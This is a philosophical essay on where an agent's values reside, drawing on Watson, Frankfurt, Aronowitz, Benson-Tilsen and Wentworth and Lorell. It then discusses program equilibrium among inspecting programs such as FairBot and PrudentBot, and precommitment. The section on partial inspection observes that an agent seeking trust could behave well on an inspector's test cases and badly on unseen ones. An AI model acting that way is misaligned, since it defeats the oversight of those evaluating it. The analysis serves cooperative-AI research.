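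Watson separates valuing from wanting. In his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Each wants to do something they see no value in, not even value that other considerations outweigh. People can also have lasting desires for things they don't value. A man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil sees no loss in giving up sex, whereas a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life may still see giving it up as a loss.

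On this view, a person has a valuational system and a motivational system. The first, together with her beliefs, yields judgements about what she should do all things considered, and the second moves her to act. The woman's valuational system ranks dinner first, but at $90,000 her motivational system would still move her to take job B. Her values are the principles and ends that she would set out, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making for a good and defensible life. So she can state most of them, and when they bear on a decision they will be among her known reasons, whereas according to the interval answer they are not.

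On Watson's account, values still have some connection to behaviour and appetite. If a supposed value never inclined an agent to act, that would count against her having it. Some things are also worth doing only because people have appetites. Someone who never got hungry and took all her nourishment in tasteless capsules would have lost something most people value, although hunger is not a judgement about what is good.

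Upbringing is a harder problem for Watson's account. He imagines someone who learned to think that divorce is always wrong and is still averse to it, though he now sees no justification for staying married. The aversion is a desire, not one of his values. But a person's cool judgements may come from his upbringing too. In the introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, a novel in which the state conditions people to like the lives it gives them, might satisfy Frankfurt's account, and he admits that the difficulty applies equally to his own. This difficulty is serious for a theory of freedom, but it matters less to the question of where values are, because one can say that these are the citizens' values, however they got them.

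The cool moment is a bigger problem here. Desires can affect a person's judgement while they last, so someone has to decide which of her moments are cool, much as someone who infers her values from her policy has to decide which of her choices are mistakes. Watson also concedes that it is something of a fiction that most people have an articulate conception of the good life. The woman may hate traffic and give up a good deal of money to avoid it, yet never think to mention quiet roads when describing how to live.

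### How the options are divided

Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely kept the religious law, but later became an atheist. Her thoughts, feelings and choices are now secular, yet she still plans her week around Shabbat, counts days from sunset, and thinks of lunch as a choice between meat and dairy, which the law keeps apart. Aronowitz thinks Masha still values parts of her old life, and that these values survive in how she divides up the possibilities. Frankfurt and Watson would disagree, because Masha disowns the law.

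Aronowitz explains the idea with reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent learns from rewards how to act. In the standard model, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a number R called the reward, and ends up in a new state s′. In one method, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect from doing a in s, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it revises the estimate:

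Q_new(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) + α · [R + γ · max Q_old(s′, a′) − Q_old(s, a)]

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, γ sets how much later rewards count, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The formula can't be applied until someone has supplied a list of states and actions, so R and Q may not be the only places to look for the agent's values. There are thousands of possible lunches, but Masha's list has two entries. If she sorted the same lunches into spicy and mild, she would learn different estimates and might eat differently, even though she enjoyed each dish as much as before.

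Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always chooses the option that he thinks will help birds most. He is buying windows. Single-pane windows are on average slightly worse for birds than double-pane ones, but it matters far more whether the coating on the glass is visible. Suppose that the number of birds that fly into each kind of window in a year is:

| | Visible coating | Transparent coating |
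|---|---|---|
| Single pane | 2 | 10 |
| Double pane | 1 | 9 |

In Aronowitz's story, Hamza chooses windows by asking himself "single or double?" If the shop stocks the four kinds equally, single-pane windows average 6 bird collisions a year and double-pane windows average 5, so he orders double-pane and may well receive the kind that nine birds a year fly into. If he had asked "visible or transparent?", the averages would have been 1.5 and 9.5. His reward is minus one for every bird, whichever question he asks. He knows about the coatings but doesn't use that knowledge when he sets out his options.

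The windows example shows that grouping affects what an agent does, but not that a grouping can carry value. To address this second claim, Aronowitz imagines three artificial agents in a hedge maze. One trims the hedges and represents their length and height. Another finds its way out and needs only a floor plan. The last clears obstacles and represents where they are and how much they weigh. Someone who saw only these representations could guess which agent had which goal, so the groupings contain information about the agents' goals. This is because a designer chose each grouping to suit a goal, balancing how well the resulting plans would work against how much computation they would take. For these agents, Aronowitz accepts that the values are in the reward and that the grouping only reflects them.

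People's groupings have other sources. Aronowitz cites an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim in which people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when the direction of movement changed, which fits a difference between French and German verbs. Masha's grouping comes from her own past. Because it carries information about value that we couldn't work out from her present rewards, Aronowitz concludes that it is part of what Masha values and that she is ambivalent. Masha could become consistent by dropping the question or caring about the answer again.

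This account is a problem for the interval answer because the grouping comes too early. Masha can count a dish's being dairy for or against it only after she has sorted her lunches that way, so the sorting helps determine her known reasons rather than taking her from those reasons to a decision. The account is also a problem for the behavioural reading of preferences. Aronowitz takes from Thoma the point that anyone using this reading has to assume what the agent sees as her options before working out which she prefers. This difficulty is easy to miss in the job example because two employers supplied the options. Someone planning a free day has to decide for herself whether she is choosing between working and relaxing or between staying in and going out.

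The weak step is from "not derived from her present rewards" to "part of what she values". The French speakers' divisions don't come from their present rewards either, and nobody would say that they value changes of direction. Masha's question, unlike theirs, came from a value, but that is a fact about her past. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether old values survive in this way. The case would be more convincing if Masha felt uneasy when someone put cheese on her burger, but then the unease would be an ordinary negative reward, and there would be no need to look for the value in her categories.

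Aronowitz sees it as an advantage of the account that it allows people to learn better values. Suppose Zaid doesn't care about birds, but spends so much time with a brother who does that he picks up his brother's way of dividing up the world. He then has some reason to start caring about birds, because it is better, other things being equal, for his values to fit together. Aronowitz isn't sure that readers will find this intuitive. It is less intuitive if the brother is a gambler and Zaid has picked up the habit of sorting horses by their odds.

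### The whole mind

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *Ah Motiva 2*, treats a value as spread across much more of the mind than its categories. His essay is part of an attempt to understand what values would have to be for people to build a very capable AI and still determine its ultimate effects. He asks where his values are when he picks up some blueberries. The circuits that control his hands would be different if his hands were much smaller. His visual system brings blueberries to his attention more readily than another person's would, and he keeps track of where the nearest ones are.

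Benson-Tilsen argues that he has to know what blueberries are to like them, and that he could learn this only by investigating the world with his hands or something else that did the same job. Whatever does that job is therefore part of what makes it true that he values blueberries, rather than just equipment that serves a deeper liking.

His other main example is friendship. Someone notices a friend in the street sooner than a slight acquaintance, and if the two have drifted apart, noticing her can revive the friendship. So can an activity that goes better with her, because it calls on skills he is used to exercising with her. Each of these habits helps to sustain the others. If everything he merely knows about her disappeared, he might still feel a moment of warmth on seeing her, but it would probably fade, since nothing would draw him back into their old ways of being together.

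Benson-Tilsen calls such values "diasystemic", meaning that each runs through many parts of the mind rather than being a separate part. He is confident of this only about human values as they now are. A more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate from its other abilities, and even a person can write down that someone is a good friend and later trust the note.

If he is right, the interval contains only a fraction of a friendship, because much of the friendship acts earlier, by shaping what a person notices and which reasons occur to him. The counterfactual answer captures more, since a complete policy would include all these habits and the way a lapsed friendship revives. But a list of what the person would do in each situation leaves out how the habits sustain one another, which seems to be why they form one value rather than dozens.

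One objection to the blueberry argument is that a value can depend on something without containing it. A letter may depend on a postman to reach its reader, but the postman isn't part of the letter. If the circuits that control someone's hands are part of his liking for blueberries, they are presumably part of his liking for the piano too, and it becomes hard to tell one value from another. The friendship example is stronger, because removing the habits and memories does seem to remove the friendship.

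Benson-Tilsen doesn't think that every value pervades the mind like this. For example, someone may value a parliamentary system of government, which is a process value, meaning that it concerns how to reach decisions. This person wants a parliament to decide how large the budget should be, what should be illegal, and questions that nobody has thought of yet. Holding this value doesn't in itself commit them to any particular answer.

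A process value doesn't come with a ready ranking of outcomes. For example, there is no answer to whether a world with the large budget ranks above a world with the small one until parliament has debated it. Someone could work out a ranking afterwards from what parliament decided. To do it in advance, they would need a language for describing every possible world, and they might need a simulation of the debates so exact that it amounted to holding them. Benson-Tilsen adds that a process value will last only if the process can adapt to new things, since a parliament that can't understand a powerful new technology will lose control to people who can.

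This is a good objection to describing all values by a utility function, but the counterfactual answer doesn't have to do that. A policy can assign "put it to parliament" to every new public question. The counterfactual answer still has trouble with situations that the agent would need new concepts to understand. If acquiring those concepts would change what she cares about, asking what she would then do runs into Shope's conditional fallacy again.

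Benson-Tilsen says people also make new values by interpreting what they already find in themselves. A man who has only ever used his voice for speaking might conclude that God gave it to him so that he could sing, and come to value singing. In an online discussion of a similar idea, one commenter said this was nothing like his own experience, in which his underlying values had stayed much the same while his knowledge had changed. He proposed a test for telling values and knowledge apart. If nobody accepted money any longer, he would stop wanting it, so money is not one of his underlying values. The test shows that he wants money for the sake of other things, but not what those things are or whether they have stayed fixed.

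### A quantity inferred from reward

In their essay on not knowing our own values, John Wentworth and David Lorell propose that people treat their values as something to learn about, with reward as the evidence. By reward they mean, roughly, the brain's own signals that something is good or bad. In their example, a man tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that he values them. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgust, and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. When someone tells him that they are very healthy, he raises his estimate without any new reward, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that having any insect in his mouth would disgust him. His disgust is therefore weaker evidence about his values than he thought, and he undoes part of the reduction.

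The last step is what statisticians call explaining away. Suppose he initially thinks there is a 30% chance that he doesn't value escamoles and, independently, a 50% chance that he has a built-in aversion to eating insects. Suppose also that either would make him feel disgust and nothing else would. The probability of disgust is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. When he feels it, the chance that he doesn't value escamoles rises to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 46%. If he then becomes certain of the aversion, that chance falls back to 30%.

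On this proposal, an agent's choices and the weighing that leads to them express her current estimate of her values, and both can be wrong at once. The woman might take job A, and be ready to take it at any salary up to $81,000, because she has overestimated how much she values her evenings. Neither her present policy nor the interval would then contain her values.

It is less clear what is being estimated. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as though they had values to discover, and a system can reason this way about things that don't exist. Suppose a program is built to believe that it lives inside the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple patterns move around a grid. If someone connected it to a webcam, it would estimate the positions of patterns that weren't there. A defence of the proposal in the comments compares values to an apple in a computer-generated video.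 There is no apple, but a viewer can still predict that a spot on it will be there a moment later. If half the screen turns blue, he will conclude that something is wrong with the television, not that half the apple has changed colour. Another commenter asked whether human values might be in models of humans rather than in humans. An AI system learning someone's values would then look for a good simplified description of her psychology that uses "values" as one of its terms.

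One reader objected at length to the apple example. Suppose someone loves singing but finds it meaningless while she is ill. She can say either that the illness is distorting her rewards, or that what she values is singing while healthy and her rewards show this correctly. With no real apple behind the screen, nothing makes one description right and the other wrong. Similarly, some people are horrified by the idea of a machine that would give them a wonderful but illusory life, while others would happily enter it, provided they forgot having done so. The reader thought that two people could disagree in this way about the same rewards, and that no evidence could settle it.

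The reply was that some uncertainty of this kind is normal. In a standard statistical model of a gas, even someone who knew the velocity of every particle would be very slightly unsure of the temperature, yet temperature is still a useful quantity. If two people draw different conclusions from the same rewards, they must have started from different assumptions, which are somewhere in their brains. But the comparison helps less than it seems to, because the data on a gas leave so little open that people with quite different starting assumptions will agree on the temperature. In the case of the machine, the data leave open whether a person values reality or only the experience of it, which is what she wanted to know.

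It is also unclear whether the judgement that a reward is misleading comes before or after the wish to disown it. One man says that a drug is wonderful, and another says that it hijacks his reward system. A commenter suggested that they differ in how they feel about the thought of pursuing the drug, and that the second man may dislike this thought for social reasons. If so, he disowns the desire, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does, and then wrongly describes this as discovering that the reward is poor evidence.

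### What can be restated

Watson's account can be restated as a narrow form of the counterfactual answer. Speaking is a way of acting, so what the woman would say in a cool moment is part of her policy, and his account gives that part priority over the rest. It can't be a form of the interval answer, because the values it ascribes to her are considerations she can report. Frankfurt's account fits the interval answer better. It counts only what the agent wants to be moved by, out of everything that leads her from her known reasons to her decision. This would exclude both the craving and the effect of reading one job offer first. Frankfurt's account fits the counterfactual answer only if no wanton would behave exactly as the unwilling addict does in every situation.

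A process value such as Benson-Tilsen's parliament is easy to state as a policy, but his claim about what human values consist of is harder to classify. Someone who thinks that values are inside the agent and that the agent's policy reveals them could accept the claim. It is not a version of the interval answer, though, because much of a friendship comes into play before a person has any reasons to weigh.

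One could fit Masha into the interval answer by starting the interval with her situation instead of her known reasons. But that would also let in the moods that affect how Moody grades essays, which the answer was meant to exclude. Now suppose Masha had a twin who asked "spicy or mild?" and yet did the same as Masha in every possible situation. On the counterfactual answer, the two have the same values, whereas Aronowitz would have to say that Masha is ambivalent about her old life and that her twin may not be.

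Wentworth and Lorell's proposal depends on whether the woman's estimates would settle. If more experience would bring her to a stable view of how much her evenings matter, her values could be what she would choose once she had reached that view. This is the counterfactual answer with a condition added. Wentworth and Lorell don't claim that her estimates would settle. If her conclusions would always depend on her starting assumptions, she has a series of estimates that each affect what she does, but they may not be estimates of anything.

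## Agents that can inspect each other

The sister of the woman with the two job offers can learn about her values by watching what she does and asking her about it, but can't observe her weighing the offers. In mutual introspection, two agents each examine how the other decides, as well as its past acts, before choosing. Computer programs can do this by reading each other's code, so they are a cleaner test of the two answers than people are.

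Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds that each have a last $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units. Fund 1 values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and Fund 2 feels the same about Town 2. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If only one cleans streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. Subtracting 20,000 and dividing by 10,000 turns this into a standard Prisoner's Dilemma, in which giving to global warming is cooperating and cleaning streets is defecting. Fund 1's payoff comes first:

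| | Fund 2 cooperates | Fund 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Fund 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each fund gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 2. They play only once, so neither can punish the other later. Even if Fund 1 were certain that Fund 2 would cooperate, it would still do better by defecting, so inspection can help only if each fund's choice depends on what it finds in the other.

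### Programs that cooperate with their copies

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens when players submit computer programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other's text first. A pair of programs is a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays fixed. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both funds submit it, each gets 2. If only one does, the other fund faces defection and gets at most 1.

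This works, but it is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the two funds' programs would probably need different code anyway, because each fund has its own causes.

Tennenholtz's program defects against a version of itself with an added comment, even though that version would do the same as the original in every situation and reaches its decisions in the same way. The copy test therefore doesn't track values, whether an agent's values lie in its counterfactual behaviour or in its introspected reasons.

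### Cooperating because of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that can cooperate with opponents that aren't identical to it. FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs if each program is encoded as a number. As long as these axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

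It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that defects if it finds no proof of at most k characters. Two of these programs cooperate when k is large. Of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty asked at several talks, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

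The proof uses Löb's theorem, which also came up in the example of the $5 and $10 bills. By this theorem, if the axioms prove □p → p, where □p means "there is a proof of p", then they also prove p.

By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove □p → p only when they also prove p. This may be surprising, since □p → p means only that p is true if the axioms prove it.

Now take two FairBots, which may be in different programming languages. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The axioms prove each of these lines:

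1. □A → B. This is the second program's rule, which anyone can read in its code.
2. □B → A. This is the first program's rule.
3. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate yields a proof that each does.
5. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 4 and 3.
6. A ∧ B. This follows from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

A and B both have proofs, so each program finds the proof it needs, and each fund gets 2. The derivation does not depend on the two texts being the same.

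Whether two such programs cooperate depends on which action requires a proof. Critch and colleagues consider a reversed FairBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, by the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates". This happens even though the reversed program cooperates by default and never exploits anyone, which makes it seem nicer than FairBot.

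Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would defect against its mirror image while the mirror image cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved it for one proof system. In that system, swapping the names of the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always take opposite actions against each other. No opponent can exploit FairBot, so FairBot must be the one that defects, which gives it a payoff of 3 and its mirror image 0.

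Even people who design such programs can misjudge them. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect", and say it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues refute this with Löb's theorem. Because the other program never defects, the conditional is true only if this program defects. A short enough proof that it defects would therefore prove the conditional and make it defect. By Löb's theorem, a statement that can be shown to follow from its own provability is provable, so the program defects. Its designers meant it to guard against exploitation, but it exploits a harmless opponent because it relies on the same kind of conditional that led an agent to take $5 instead of $10.

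### Running the other program

A program could also run its opponent to find out what the opponent will do. But if each program starts by running the other, neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action.

When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each program in the chain has a probability e of cooperating outright and ending the chain, so the chain contains 1/e programs on average. If e is 1%, the average is 100 programs, and only about 5% of chains go beyond 300. The last program cooperates and all the others copy its move, so both funds get 2.

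A fund that submitted a program that always defects would get 3 with probability e and 1 otherwise, or

3e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 2e

With e at 1%, this is 1.02. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. Each percentage point of defection gains the fund 0.01 but loses it 0.02 × (1 − e), because the other program defects more often. As long as e is below one half, the fund does best by always cooperating.

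Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, compare this to a repeated game that takes place inside the programs. Copying the other's last move is the strategy "tit for tat", except that here the earlier rounds never happened. Simulation has a practical advantage over proof, because a program can run a large neural network even though it may be impossible to prove anything about what the network will do. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) shows that a FairBot that looks for proofs and one that runs its opponent cooperate with each other.

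The method is harder to use with three players. Each program now has two others to run, so each simulation starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. With e at 1%, that is 1.98, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at every step. Running only one opponent, picked at random, keeps the number down but can make it impossible to determine whom to punish. Suppose Player 1 runs Player 2's program and sees it defect. Player 2 may be greedy, or it may have run Player 3's program, seen that defect, and be punishing it. Player 1 can't tell which reason applies from Player 2's behaviour alone.

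Cooper and colleagues solve this problem with more information about behaviour, although it seems to call for reading reasons. They give all the programs access to the same random numbers, so that each can run all the others at every earlier step and still finish. Player 1 can then see the whole history of simulated moves, including who defected first.

### Do these programs read behaviour or reasons?

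The program that runs its opponent responds only to behaviour, so it treats two opponents alike if they behave the same way. It runs the opponent's code, without examining it, solely to find out what the opponent would do in a situation that hasn't arisen, which is the evidence that someone who holds the counterfactual answer wants.

FairBot examines the other program's code only to establish what that program will do. Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot, too, responds only to behaviour, not to the reasons behind it. Suppose the axioms prove that programs Y and Z take the same action against every opponent. Then anyone with a proof that Y will cooperate with FairBot can extend it to a proof that Z will, so FairBot treats Y and Z alike.

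This holds for a FairBot with no limit on its search. A FairBot with a limit also responds to how easily it can prove what its opponent will do. Critch and colleagues imagine opponents that would cooperate but are written in tangled "spaghetti code", with no short proof that they would. FairBot defects against them, but cooperates with plainly written programs that act the same way. Cooperation may sometimes be hard to prove even when the code is tidy. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except one named opponent. It looks for a proof that it is facing that opponent, and cooperates if it finds none. To cooperate in return, FairBot would have to prove that this search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof can be short enough for FairBot to find.

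Barasz and colleagues also describe JustBot, which cooperates with another program if it can prove that the program would cooperate with FairBot. FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so the two take the same action against every opponent. But FairBot checks how the other program will treat FairBot itself, while JustBot checks how the program would treat a third party and ignores how JustBot itself will fare.

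The two women agreed about every salary, one because she loved her evenings and the other because of her mother's rule, but they probably differed in some situation nobody had thought of. FairBot and JustBot can't differ in this way, because Barasz and colleagues' result covers every possible opponent. On the counterfactual answer, the two programs have the same values, if programs this simple have values at all. On the process reading of the interval answer, they may have different values, because FairBot returns cooperation that it predicts it will receive, and nothing in JustBot does this.

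The difference can matter a great deal to whoever submitted the program. Against an opponent that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot, FairBot cooperates and gets 2. JustBot can prove that this opponent would cooperate with FairBot, so it cooperates too, but the opponent defects and JustBot gets 0. The two programs have the same policy and take the same action against this opponent, but they get different payoffs.

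A defender of the counterfactual answer can reply by describing the situations differently. FairBot and JustBot agree in every situation if we list situations by the opponent's code, but not if we list them by how the opponent will treat whoever is facing it. FairBot always defects against a program that will defect against it, while JustBot sometimes cooperates with a program that will exploit it. This seems a good reply, but a policy was meant to assign actions to what an agent could observe, and both programs observe the same code. To get the right result, the defender must already know that being exploited oneself is a different situation from seeing someone else exploited.

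Another of Barasz and colleagues' results favours the counterfactual answer. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 2, although it could safely have defected and got 3. They think defecting would be right, because many things in the world resemble that program. A cold virus, for example, could mutate and put you in hospital but doesn't, and nobody repays it by infecting their friends. So they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a program that always cooperates.

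PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and, using slightly stronger axioms, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second condition concerns a match that isn't taking place. Barasz and colleagues show that a program of this kind that checks only how its opponent will treat it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against a program that always cooperates, because both opponents provably cooperate with it and differ only in how they would treat others.

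The philosopher Adam Morton asks how much an agent could learn about another's preferences just by knowing which choices are best. In Morton (2001), *Psychology for Cooperators*, an agent A consults an oracle that names her best choice in any situation but never explains it. Suppose A and B each choose between two options, with these payoffs, A's first:

| | B chooses b1 | B chooses b2 |
|---|---|---|
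| A chooses a1 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A chooses a2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A can't see the table. The oracle says that a2 is best for her. She then asks what would be best if B's only option were b1, and what would be best if it were b2. The answers are a1 and a2. Since a2 is in fact best, A can infer that B will choose b2, and so that he prefers what b2 leads to. Morton concludes that an ideally rational agent with such an oracle for every strategic situation involving her and another person could deduce all of the other person's preferences that bear on those choices.

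If Morton is right, A would learn nothing about those preferences from inspecting B's mind that she couldn't learn from complete knowledge of the best choices. But he assumes that every agent makes the choice that best satisfies its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't get that kind of assumption from behaviour alone. It also doesn't help with FairBot and JustBot, whose code doesn't mention payoffs. The payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 belong to the funds. As Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, the theory of program equilibrium assumes rational designers and doesn't say how the program itself should reason. FairBot's code contains a rule for cooperating but no preference for cooperation.

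### Settled for the inspector, still to do for the agent

Once the first FairBot has its proof, it has nothing left to find out about the second one's decision. The second program's known reason, so far as a program can have one, is that the first will cooperate. The rule "if there is a proof, cooperate" takes it from this reason to its own cooperation. The first FairBot has that rule as a premise, in line 1 of the derivation, so it can deduce what the second will do, with no interval left between the reason and the decision.

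The second program must also run the rule. It can have the rule as a premise, since it has access to its own code, but having a premise about what it does when it finds a proof is not the same as doing it. This is Carroll's regress again, but it is harmless to an inspector, which only has to determine whether the other program will take the step.

The derivation also gives each FairBot a proof of its own cooperation, because line 6 covers both programs. When the two are exact copies, each has to prove "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", which is as much about its own act as about the other's. It therefore cooperates because of a prediction that it will cooperate. White thought that agents should not use such predictions when deliberating about the act they concern. But here the prediction is also about the other program, which makes it a good reason to cooperate.

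The second program's code still settles what it will do, so its decision could not go either way. This fits the process reading, on which an agent's value is a weighing that someone else could in principle follow from beginning to end. On the free-choice reading, nothing about the agent settles her choice until she makes it, so nobody could prove beforehand that she will cooperate, and FairBot would defect against her. She might avoid this by committing in advance, so that FairBot could prove that she will cooperate.

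Critch and colleagues describe a FairBot that looks for a proof that the other agent will cooperate with probability at least q, and then itself cooperates with probability q. When two of these meet, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, if k is large and q is at least one half. With q at 0.9, that is at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent. An inspector can therefore trust someone whose choice isn't settled, as long as the probability of each choice is. But if a person's values lie in how she makes the choice that those probabilities leave open, the inspector can't learn anything about her values from the probabilities.

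### Seeing only part of how another decides

So far each program has had the other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that get only probabilities for which program they are facing. Their cautious version of FairBot adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it defects if the total is only 70%. It can still be exploited when the total reaches 80%, because the real opponent may be a program it would not cooperate with.

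They prove that some kinds of partial information are useless. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the first player likes, fixed choices of program can sustain exactly the same outcomes as the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both players defect, because a fund could swap a cooperative program for a defecting one without the other fund's program reacting. Testing has this weakness, because if an inspector sees only how a program behaves on a list of test cases, the designer can make it behave well on those and badly on the rest.

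This makes the evidence for the counterfactual answer less secure than it was when the woman was choosing between jobs. She had no reason to choose differently when nobody was recording her choices, but an agent that wants others to trust it does, and it can gain most by doing so in the choices they never see. Even someone who thinks values consist only of choices can guard against this by reading the process that produces them.

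More information seems to help cooperation overall. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones spread. They used slightly different payoffs, with 0 for mutual defection and −1 for a lone cooperator. When the programs could read each other completely, every population ended up fully cooperative, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Cooperation fell as the programs were made harder to read, apart from a few narrow exceptions where they could see very little.

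Critch and colleagues think that institutions might use FairBot's reasoning. Suppose two companies have inspected each other's policies and staff, and each has a firm policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Both sign a statement that they will cooperate. The statement is circular and nothing enforces it, but each company can verify it from the inspection records, and cooperates because it has verified it. Critch and colleagues also warn that companies that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to expect defection may start to defect once they can inspect each other. How far Löb's theorem applies to companies is conjectural. Barasz and colleagues say that applying their results to governments and corporations wouldn't be straightforward, and that people's ability to read one another bears only "the slightest analogy" to programs exchanging code.

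People are still not opaque to each other. The philosopher David Gauthier called them translucent, because others can see what they are disposed to do, though not with certainty. We can work out how well they would have to see for conditional cooperation to pay. Suppose conditional cooperators make up a share r of the population and everyone else always defects. When two conditional cooperators meet, they recognise each other with probability p and cooperate, and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a defector, she mistakes him for a cooperator with probability q, and he exploits her. With the payoffs used here, their averages are:

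Conditional cooperator: r(1 + p) + (1 − r)(1 − q)

Defector: r(1 + 2q) + (1 − r)

The conditional cooperator does better when

p / q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population are conditional cooperators, they do better than defectors only if they recognise each other (with probability p) more than three times as often as defectors fool them (with probability q). When p is 60% and q is 10%, conditional cooperators get an average payoff of 1.25 and defectors get 1.10. If q rises to 25%, conditional cooperators get 1.175 and defectors get 1.25. When only a tenth of the population are conditional cooperators, p has to be more than 11 times q, because most of the agents they meet are defectors who might fool them.

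## Committing in advance and acting when the time comes

A conditional cooperator benefits from other people's confidence that she will cooperate, which they form before she has done anything. When her turn comes, she may find that cooperating now would only cost her money. She may therefore not do what she committed to do.

To precommit is to fix now what one will do in a later situation. To enact a commitment is to carry it out by choice when that situation arrives. Ulysses precommits without enacting his commitment. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and still get home, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax, and row past the island. He keeps to his plan, but the ropes leave him no choice at the time. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, counts this as successful self-management but not self-governance,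 because the ropes stop Ulysses from governing himself when the Sirens call.

### Ropes, bets and resolutions

Ropes are a constraint, which removes an option. An incentive leaves the option open but makes it less attractive, and a resolution changes nothing outside the agent. The woman who puts dinner with her children first, but expects she would take job B for $90,000, could try any of these. She could sign a contract that commits her to job A for two years. She could bet a friend that she will stay at A. Since she is indifferent between the jobs when B pays $81,500, B at $90,000 is worth $8,500 a year more to her than A. A forfeit of $9,000 a year would therefore keep her at A, but not if B offered $100,000. Or she could resolve to refuse B.

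Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, quotes a definition from economics that covers both the contract and the bet. A commitment device is an arrangement by which an agent makes some of her future choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". She must be willing to pay for that effect even if she gets nothing else from it, and the arrangement can't have a strategic purpose towards other people. This last condition excludes many of the commitments that interest decision theorists, because those commitments are made only for their effect on someone else.

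If the woman turns down $90,000 because of the bet, she enacts her commitment, since nothing forced her to. But she may be thinking only of the $9,000 and no longer of dinner. So enacting a commitment doesn't show that the value behind it still motivates the person.

Resolutions are harder to explain, because it isn't obvious what makes people keep them. Chris_Leong, in *Pre-Commitment*, suggests that someone who decides today to work on an assignment tomorrow gives herself an additional reason to do it, which is to keep her commitments to herself. The entry also mentions a stricter view from game theory, on which she has precommitted only if the penalty for backing out is greater than anything she could gain by it. On that view, a resolution would bind her only if breaking it caused enough guilt or loss of self-respect to outweigh any gain.

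Chris_Leong also distinguishes formal from effective precommitment. A formal precommitment is a specific step that others can see, such as announcing the plan, handing over a deposit or, for a program, rewriting its own code. An effective precommitment needs no such step. In a deterministic universe, an agent is already effectively precommitted to whatever it will do, and someone who knew enough about the agent and its surroundings could predict it. On this view, a formal precommitment differs only in being easier to predict. That seems right for whoever is doing the predicting, but it also means that everyone who is going to break a promise is effectively precommitted to breaking it. Effective precommitment is just an agent's policy, and an agent can have a policy without having committed itself to anything.

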